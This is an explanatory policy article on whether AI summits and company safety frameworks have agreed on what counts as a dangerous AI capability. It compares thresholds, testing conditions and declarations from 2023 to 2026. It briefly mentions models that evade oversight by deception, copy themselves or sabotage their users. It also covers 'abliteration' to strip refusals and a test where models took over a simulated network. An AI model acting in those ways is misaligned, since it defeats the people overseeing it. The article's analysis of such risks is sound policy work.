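# Can Summits Agree on What Counts as a Dangerous AI Capability?

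## What would countries have to agree on to share a definition of a dangerous AI capability?

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause or enable severe harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack unaided or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Governments have met repeatedly to discuss such capabilities since a first summit in Britain in 2023, and in several joint statements they have promised common thresholds or testing standards. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Call, promising a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Its full text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), does not define a dangerous capability.

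At the start of 2026, nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), although that had been a stated goal of the Seoul summit in 2024. Part of the difficulty is that governments can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on which result is too dangerous.

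### Models, tests and safety frameworks

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They used "frontier" for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, and evading human control through deception. They conceded that it was unclear which capabilities counted as "sufficiently dangerous", and that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

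Later definitions of a frontier model tend to depend on how capable it is compared with other models, instead of how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that wording and proposes a similar definition, covering general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, today's frontier models will stop qualifying as better ones appear. A specialised system that only searches for toxic molecules would not qualify, however dangerous its output, because it is not general-purpose.

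In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do in some area, and score the results. The score depends partly on the testers' skill, because a model may fail a task under one prompt and succeed under another. Testers draw out the model's ability with better prompts, software tools, more time and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation.

Many of the feared harms involve a person using a model. For these harms, the relevant quantity is uplift, meaning how much more the person can do with the model than with the means they already had. Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people access to the model, withholding it from others and comparing how they do.

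Developers use such measurements in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the capability thresholds a company watches for and what it will do at each. Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes a capability threshold as a preset level at which the risk under existing safeguards rises meaningfully and the safeguards need an upgrade. The review found that Anthropic defined only one of its thresholds, on AI research, in numbers, and did not indicate how it would take that measurement.

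### The five parts of a definition

For two laboratories to test the same model and get the same answer, governments would first have to agree on the area of harm, the actor and scenario, the level of ability, the test and its conditions, and what happens once a model meets the definition. Few governments would object to a phrase like "could enable a major cyberattack" in a joint statement, but no laboratory could test a model against it.

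The area of harm is the easy part of the definition to agree on. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points to testing regimes in China, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union that differ in much else but share the premise that somebody should check a model for the same four dangers before its release. Developers' own lists also overlap heavily: cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two governments can therefore both write "cyber" and believe they share a definition when they have agreed only on the area of harm.

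Governments start to disagree over the word "enable", which may mean that the model carries out the attack alone, helps a person who could not otherwise manage one, or makes an expert faster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides a cyber scenario into an actor, a target and a vector, which is the sequence of events by which the actor turns a threat into harm. The target determines the defence level, and the actor and vector determine the intent. For the worked example, suppose governments choose the model acting alone. A person supplies only a goal, the target is the network of a mid-sized company with fully updated software, and the model has to get from an ordinary employee's account to control of the whole network. This also defines "major", since whoever controls the whole network can halt the company's business.

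Countries would also have to agree on a level of ability, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts at great expense differs from one that usually succeeds at low cost. For example, they could set the threshold at success in at least half of all attempts, each limited to 48 hours and $5,000 of computing. If the definition instead covered a human attacker using the model, they would need to set a level of uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and a baseline for measuring it. The baseline matters because the same model can give large uplift over a search engine and hardly any over last year's models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies the lack of a common baseline as an unsolved problem, since developers measure added risk against different starting points.

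Countries would also have to agree on how to run the test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, illustrates how many conditions a laboratory must state. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises, and the institute planted no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were at work on the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A second laboratory that added a defender or left the safeguards on could get a different result from the same model. A laboratory that counted crashed runs as failures, instead of counting only completed runs, would also report a lower success rate.

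Countries also have to agree on the number of runs, because chance alone can lead two laboratories to opposite results on the same model. Suppose the model's true success rate is 60 per cent, above the agreed threshold of half, and each run is independent. A laboratory that makes ten runs will get five or more successes about 83 per cent of the time, and will otherwise wrongly report that the model falls short. Two laboratories making ten runs each will therefore contradict one another in about 28 per cent of cases (2 × 0.83 × 0.17). With a hundred runs each, the figure falls to about 3 per cent. The worked definition now calls for one hundred runs on an agreed version of an agreed network, with safeguards off, no defenders, a fixed set of tools, and crashed runs repeated.

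Finally, countries would have to agree on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and even specialists disagree about this. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024 and scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents largely accepted that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should add safeguards (1.23) and notify the government (1.04). They were less supportive of using such thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50), which drew some of the widest disagreement in the survey. Respondents from private companies averaged 0.5 on notifying an independent public body, while everyone else averaged 1.33.

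The table sets the finished example beside the answers a second government might give. Both governments and all their figures are invented.

| Part of the definition | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Area of harm | Cyberattack | Cyberattack |
| Actor and scenario | The model alone takes over the network of a mid-sized company | A criminal with basic training uses the model to break into a hospital |
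| Level of ability | Success in at least half of runs, each within 48 hours and $5,000 | The criminal needs half the time that older tools would take |
| Test and conditions | 100 runs on an agreed simulated network, safeguards off, no defenders | A trial with 60 volunteers, half of them with the model, safeguards on |
| What follows | The developer informs the government within three days | The developer may not release the model |

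A model could meet country A's definition but not country B's, and both governments could still sign a statement of concern about models that enable major cyberattacks. If B then adopted A's scenario and test, both countries would get the same score from the same model, say 70 successes in 100 attempts. B might still consider a model dangerous only if it scored 90, or it might want to ban a model that scored 70 when A wants only a notification.

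### Four kinds of limit

Officials and researchers use "threshold" for limits on different quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop that the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held at the Paris summit of February 2025, warns that there are no universally accepted definitions of the types of threshold. The distinctions below follow Schuett and colleagues, except on safeguards. They include the matching safeguards in the definition of a capability threshold, but acknowledge that others treat safeguards as a response to crossing it. This section separates the capability from the response, which makes it easier to see which of the two governments disagree about.

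A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which some action should follow. Government A's "half of runs" is one.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models with systemic risk, while a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶, ten times as many. Computation is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger on its own, because better data and more efficient methods produce more ability from the same computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and the surveyed experts widely agreed that it should not by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

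A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of a harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, wants the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might allow at most a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a given model enables an attack costing over a billion dollars. Risk thresholds come closest to what governments care about, but they are also the hardest to check, because converting a test score into a risk requires estimating who would attack, how often, and how well the victims would defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues propose making these estimates with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives, and they work through the case of phishing. The surveyed experts wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions on release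 (1.22), but their average was exactly zero on whether exceeding one should automatically block release, mainly because they distrusted current methods of estimating risk.

A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that its proposers want banned whatever the safeguards. Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several in March 2024, including that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. Countries would still have to define each one. The cyberattack proposal specifies that the AI system itself carries out the attack, but not how large a loss counts as serious or which test would show that a system has the ability.

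### What a declaration is in law

International lawyers distinguish treaties, which international law governs, from political commitments, which have only political or moral force. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, lists the usual signs of each. "Shall", "agree" and clauses on entry into force point towards a treaty, while "should", "intend" and the title "Declaration" point towards a political commitment. No single sign is decisive. A drafting committee of the UN's International Law Commission took the same view in June 2026. Its chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) that an agreement's status depends on whether the participants intended to bind themselves, and that where they did not state their intention, lawyers weigh all the evidence together, case by case.

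The Paris Call shows that a document's label alone is a weak guide to its legal status. The French presidency published it as a call (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), while the Dutch government published it as a declaration. The signatories wrote "we agree to publish" certain findings, and "agree" is a verb used in treaties. But the text has no clauses on consent to be bound, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, and company executives signed it alongside heads of government. On that evidence, it is a political commitment. A government that signed it and then tested models in its own way would break a promise but would not violate international law.

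States often choose this form on purpose. Hollis gives lack of time and uncertainty as reasons a state might avoid committing to a legal agreement. Both apply to AI, where test results can go from no successes to complete success from one model to the next.

### Why governments want common definitions

The most immediate reason to share a definition is to compare evaluation results. The Paris signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, but a common format is of little use if one country's score comes from a hundred runs with safeguards off and another's from ten with safeguards on. According to the text on Government.nl, the signatories also see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing early signals of serious harm. An official who hears from abroad that a model has crossed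 a cyber threshold needs to know which scenario and level the other country used before deciding what to do.

The longer-term reason is that a state can give a political commitment legal effect by writing it into domestic law or a treaty, and lawmakers who do so will need wording precise enough to enforce. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14), but they cared more that outsiders could verify them (1.56).

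Participants in the OECD workshop warned against groupthink and against holding every domain to the same standard when the evidence differs so much between established problems, such as cybercrime, and more novel risks, such as those from autonomous AI. They wanted thresholds reassessed regularly against a broad range of possible harms. A common definition makes reassessment slower, since every government that adopted it has to accept each change.

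## What have the AI summits agreed about dangerous capabilities?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments repeatedly agreed that advanced AI models could cause severe harm and should be tested, but not on how capable a model must be to count as too dangerous. None of their joint texts contains a numerical limit on capabilities or a test that a laboratory could run to tell whether a model is too capable. They came closest in Seoul in May 2024, where ministers described two kinds of dangerous capability and hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the next summit. The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds.

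| Text and date | Signatories | US and China | Words on thresholds | Words on evaluation | Number or test named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed | None | Safety testing by developers; "appropriate evaluation metrics" | None |
| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 AI companies, later 20 | Companies from both | Each company sets thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Internal and external evaluations | None |
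| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US only | Ministers to work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | Defining and measuring capabilities that could pose severe risks | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 57 states and bodies | China only | None | None on dangerous capabilities | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February | Both signed | None | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | None |
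| New Delhi company commitments, February 2026 | Indian and foreign AI companies | Companies only | None | Evaluation in more languages and settings | None |
| G7 growth statement, 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders | US only (China is not a member) | None | None | None |
| G7 call on children's safety online, 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders | US only (China is not a member) | None | "Common standards in assessments methodologies", for minors' safety | None |
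| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September; 21 countries a day later | Neither | "When capability thresholds are crossed" | Mandatory testing before release; independent evaluation | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine governments; nine companies, or ten with Sakana AI | Neither | None | Common technical standards, tools and methodologies | None |

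The United States and China have both signed only two of these texts, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and neither mentions thresholds. Of the two government texts that do, China signed neither and the US signed only the earlier one. The mention of thresholds may not be the reason, since the US also didn't sign the 2025 Paris statement, which has none.

### Bletchley: the areas of harm

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration says that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added that such models might amplify the risk of disinformation. The harm could come from deliberate misuse, or from a model that its developers fail to control because it does not behave as they intended.

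This settled the area of harm, the easiest part of a definition. The signatories did not say what a model would have to do in cybersecurity, or who would have to be using it, before it became a concern. They defined the frontier by comparison with other models, as general-purpose models, and relevant narrow systems, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Taken literally, "today" is November 2023, so the phrase would now cover many cheap, ordinary models. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments six months later used almost the same words but left out "today's", so that the frontier moves as the best models improve.

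The governments gave developers most of the responsibility for evaluation. They affirmed that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including through testing. They also encouraged those companies to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The governments' own agenda was to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop national policies, including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. They recognised that countries' approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, which allowed each country to choose its own metrics.

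A smaller group of governments, without China, met leading AI companies on the second day and agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. They did not settle which test results should delay a release.

### Seoul: a promise to propose thresholds

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' meeting, but China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

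In that statement, governments described dangerous capabilities for the first time. At Bletchley they had listed only areas of harm. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Their other example was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

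The weapons example is closer to a definition than anything governments have jointly signed since. It specifies an area of harm, an actor (anyone but a state) and a rough scenario, in which the model helps a person instead of acting alone. But it describes the required level of ability only with the word "meaningfully", and doesn't specify an amount of uplift or a baseline to measure it against.

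The oversight example has a different gap, because the ministers left open whether a model would count if it were very good at deceiving people but hardly ever did so. They wrote of a model's capability or propensity to evade oversight, meaning what it can do or what it tends to do. Testers measure a capability by pushing the model to succeed, and a propensity by watching whether the model does the thing without being asked.

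The ministers planned to fill some of these gaps. They wrote that assessing the risk might involve defining and measuring the capabilities that could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigations. They also set out to identify thresholds at which the risk would become severe without such mitigations. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the next summit, which France would host in February 2025, less than nine months later. This was a modest promise, because they stated only an ambition to propose thresholds and did not commit to proposing or adopting any.

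The day before, sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from the United States and Zhipu AI from China, and four more companies joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the time of the French summit. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The companies would assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, explain how they had chosen the threshold, and give examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model.

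The companies were much firmer than the ministers about what should follow from a dangerous result, but each company would define that result for itself. It could express its threshold as a capability, an estimate of risk, a level of safeguards or a mixture of these, and it would take advice from its home government "as appropriate". Two companies could fully keep the commitment and still have thresholds that nobody could compare. Only the ministers' work could have produced a common threshold, so what became of that work matters more for a shared definition than the failure of some companies to publish their frameworks on time.

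### Paris, February 2025: the promise lapses

The Centre for Future Generations' paper *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged governments to set interim thresholds and keep updating them. It argued that the first thresholds would have to be provisional because AI safety lacks the experimental evidence on which more mature industries base their limits.

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to include innovation and economic opportunity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, describes discussions of risk as "excised" from the programme. Companies presented their safety frameworks offsite, in Paris hotels, at sessions the participating organisations had arranged in a hurry. The newly released International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, was discussed in a back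 room.

The Paris summit's closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Fifty-seven states and bodies signed it, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit*, but the US and Britain did not. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not take up the ministers' work on thresholds or set a new date for it.

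The ministers therefore did not keep their promise in any form that a laboratory or a regulator could use. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* goes further, accusing the summit of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. That is fair of the statement but a little too strong for the summit as a whole, because the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held their workshop on risk thresholds there. However, the participants were still deciding what to call the different types of threshold. An expert workshop also cannot replace a proposal from governments, and almost a year later Jackson and colleagues still could not find an authoritative set of thresholds.

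The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights and the future of work. It attributed Britain's refusal to sign the statement partly to a strategic alignment with the US. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Neither account points to a dispute over where a threshold should lie, which governments had not yet begun to debate.

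### New Delhi: wide support and little on danger

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. When the Indian government announced the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, more than any other text in the series.

Secure and trusted AI was one of the summit's seven themes. The signatories described "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for public trust, and they took note of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. They did not name any dangerous capabilities or renew the promise made in Seoul.

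Indian and foreign AI companies made two voluntary commitments at the same summit. One was to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, so that governments could follow its effects on jobs and skills. The other was to strengthen evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. These evaluations are mainly meant to find out whether a model works well for, say, a speaker of Tamil or Swahili. They can also reveal safety problems, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But a company could keep this commitment without checking whether its model helps someone to build a weapon.

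### Evian: standards for children's safety

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. Bitter (2026) wrote in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that they unanimously agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. If those standards were meant for frontier models, this would be the strongest commitment on testing that the US has made at any of these meetings.

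The words Bitter quotes come from the G7 leaders' call on protecting children and young people online, and the quotation stops before the end of the sentence. The leaders wrote that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The copy in "The World and Japan" Database (2026), dated 17 June, has the same ending. The leaders were concerned with how chatbots, recommendation systems and similar technologies affect people under 18. The call does not cover cyberattacks by AI, mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. Even for children, the leaders did not quite agree to adopt common standards. They said such standards are beneficial and promised to work with others to support research and evaluations.

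The same call contains the nearest thing to a red line in any of these texts. The leaders described the prohibition of child sexual abuse material, grooming and sexual extortion as a "non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI systems. They could be categorical because most legal systems already treat these uses and outputs as crimes, and nobody has to measure what a model can do to know that such an image is forbidden. A model capable of cyberattacks may produce no forbidden output until someone uses it for an attack, so governments would have to agree on a test for that capability.

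The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), another Evian document, also mentions frontier models. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to continue discussing the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". Neither request includes a threshold or test.

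DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that access to the models was a main concern of the Evian meeting. This was partly because of events the previous week. On 12 June, according to Bitter, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security, and the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. The US government's view of the danger thus decided what people in every other G7 country could use. Its allies had no agreed definition of a dangerous capability to check that decision against, and they did not write one at Evian. According to reports that Bitter describes, the meeting did produce a US-led "trusted partner" programme, alongside further efforts by the other members to depend less on American AI.

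### The Call for Control: a meeting when a model crosses a threshold

In September 2026, a one-page appeal headed by the leaders of Norway and Finland returned to the subject of thresholds. Counts of its signatories differ because the list was still growing. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

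Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the early signatories. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

The signatories called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, along with independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

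Such an institution would work as an alarm. Countries would agree in advance on a level of ability, and somebody would test new models against it. Once a model reached that level, the institution would call governments together to decide what to do. The advantage is that governments need not agree on a response beforehand, because only the meeting is automatic. Governments A and B in the worked example could both accept that, even though one wanted a notification and the other a ban. They would still need to agree on the same scenario, level and test.

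The signatories named no threshold, nobody to set one and nobody to declare that a model had crossed it. Stanciuc described the body as convening states when AI capabilities cross "agreed-upon thresholds", but the word "agreed-upon" is not in the original. It is a natural reading, since a threshold that only some states accept could hardly be used to convene the rest, but the signatories had not agreed on any threshold.

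If the proposed institution had existed, it would have had to decide whether the Zero Energy results from Britain's AI Security Institute counted as a crossing. A government that wanted a meeting could have cited the models' perfect record, and one that did not could have cited the lack of defenders and the setup error. The September text would not have settled the disagreement.

The call for "mandatory" testing has a similar gap. The signatories addressed it to companies in a non-binding appeal, and did not specify which government would require the testing or what a model would have to pass. They were more practical about who should be able to judge the results, writing that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Without that access, most of the states that the institution convened would have to trust the few that can test a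 frontier model, or the company that built it.

### The Paris Call: who signed, and what they agreed

Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video, to discuss the safety of advanced AI. The published lists of who signed the resulting Paris Call do not match.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) repeated that list, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gave the same countries and companies. The Dutch government's list, published on Government.nl on the morning of 10 November,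 adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI.

The Dutch list probably includes more governments because it is later. A note on the Canadian page stated that the declaration was open to new endorsements and "is being updated", so nine is probably the better count of governments. New endorsements would not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list, and its status is uncertain. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

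Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the US did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Five of the nine governments had also endorsed the September appeal, but Britain, France and Japan were not on its early lists.

The published texts also differ by one important word. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch and Élysée copies add verification. Countries could not trust a threshold without some way to check each other's results, but the word appears only in this opening list of priorities. The commitments that follow contain no procedure for such checks.

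The signatories' main commitment on testing is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies". They intend to concentrate on misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy and from models whose aims diverge from those of their developers. They also see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes, in making methods and results more comparable.

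The shared repository that countries agreed to create might hold benchmarking tools, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols (instructions for deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). These could bring countries closer to a common test, but would not give them an agreed score at which to act.

Where the signatories mentioned limits, they left each country to set them. They committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Because these standards are national, two signatories could both comply even if one required a developer to withdraw a model that the other allowed on sale.

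The developers made some promises that do not depend on any threshold. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, in a form consistent with existing practices. They committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but did not agree on what a model would have to do to be shut down.

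The developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering a model's internal parameters so that it stops refusing requests. If users can download a model and remove its safeguards, a test with the safeguards on will understate what those users can do with it. The developers accepted the need to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), but they did not agree on a common test condition.

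The Paris text is more cautiously worded on early warning than the September one. The September signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene states when a threshold was reached. In Paris, governments and companies saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The early signals they want to share could in principle include a test result, but each participant would have to judge for itself which results were alarming.

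CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, objected that the declaration was too weak, according to Stanciuc, whose report carried a summary identifying the missing element as "shared risk limits". CeSIA's newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), published around the time of the New Delhi summit, argued for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The new agency could set common red lines and verify that countries observed them. CeSIA believes that voluntary principles are bound to be neglected, circumvented or ignored.

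The complaint that the Paris text sets no limits is correct, but it is separate from the complaint that the text is not binding. Governments could have put a common limit in a voluntary declaration, much as the companies in Seoul promised to publish their own limits. They could also have signed a treaty requiring them to test every frontier model without agreeing on which results were unacceptable. The Paris signatories did neither, and a binding version of the same text would still have left each country to decide what is too dangerous.

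After the meeting, Macron wrote that "all" had made commitments on three priorities: evaluating the risks of the most advanced models independently and publicly, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers responsible. "All" overstates the agreement, because the US took part but did not sign. The three priorities match the text, though, and Macron did not claim to have secured a common limit.

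The most recent statement of this kind is the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, which followed a meeting that King Charles III convened. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as a framework of human values that does not define a dangerous capability or aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

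## How closely do the thresholds of companies and governments match?

No summit has settled a threshold, so the definitions in use come from companies and individual governments. They cover much the same harms but match closely only in places. Anthropic and OpenAI use almost the same words to describe the person who might make a known biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has none. Governments mostly define the harm they fear, such as a billion dollars of damage, and leave each developer to decide which capabilities would make that harm likely.

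### The texts compared

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and one automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets a High threshold and a more severe Critical one for each. OpenAI chose areas where the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without frontier AI) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

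The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with two kinds of limit. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning, and crossing a "red line" means the risk is intolerable.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Most of the policies share a basic structure of capability thresholds, evaluations and safeguards, but this structure does not guarantee quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost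 none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified a capability at which they would pause development.

Among governments, the EU has the most detailed text. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories then define their own risk tiers based on what a model can do.

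California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

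China's national AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not law. A standards committee published its second version in September 2025. The framework grades an AI system's risks by how capable the system is, where people use it and how widely. It lists dangerous uses but sets no capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous.

### Chemical and biological weapons

| Text | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
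|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse without a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
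| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can run the laboratory work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| EU code | Malicious actors | Design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much more easily or with more effect |
| California | Anyone | Create or release such a weapon with "expert-level assistance" |
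| China's national framework | Anyone | Obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold are the closest match between any two companies in the table. Both concern a person with some scientific training but no special expertise, though they set the level of harm differently. A model that helped such a person make a small quantity of a known toxin could meet OpenAI's definition, while Anthropic would also ask whether the person could deploy it and cause catastrophic damage.

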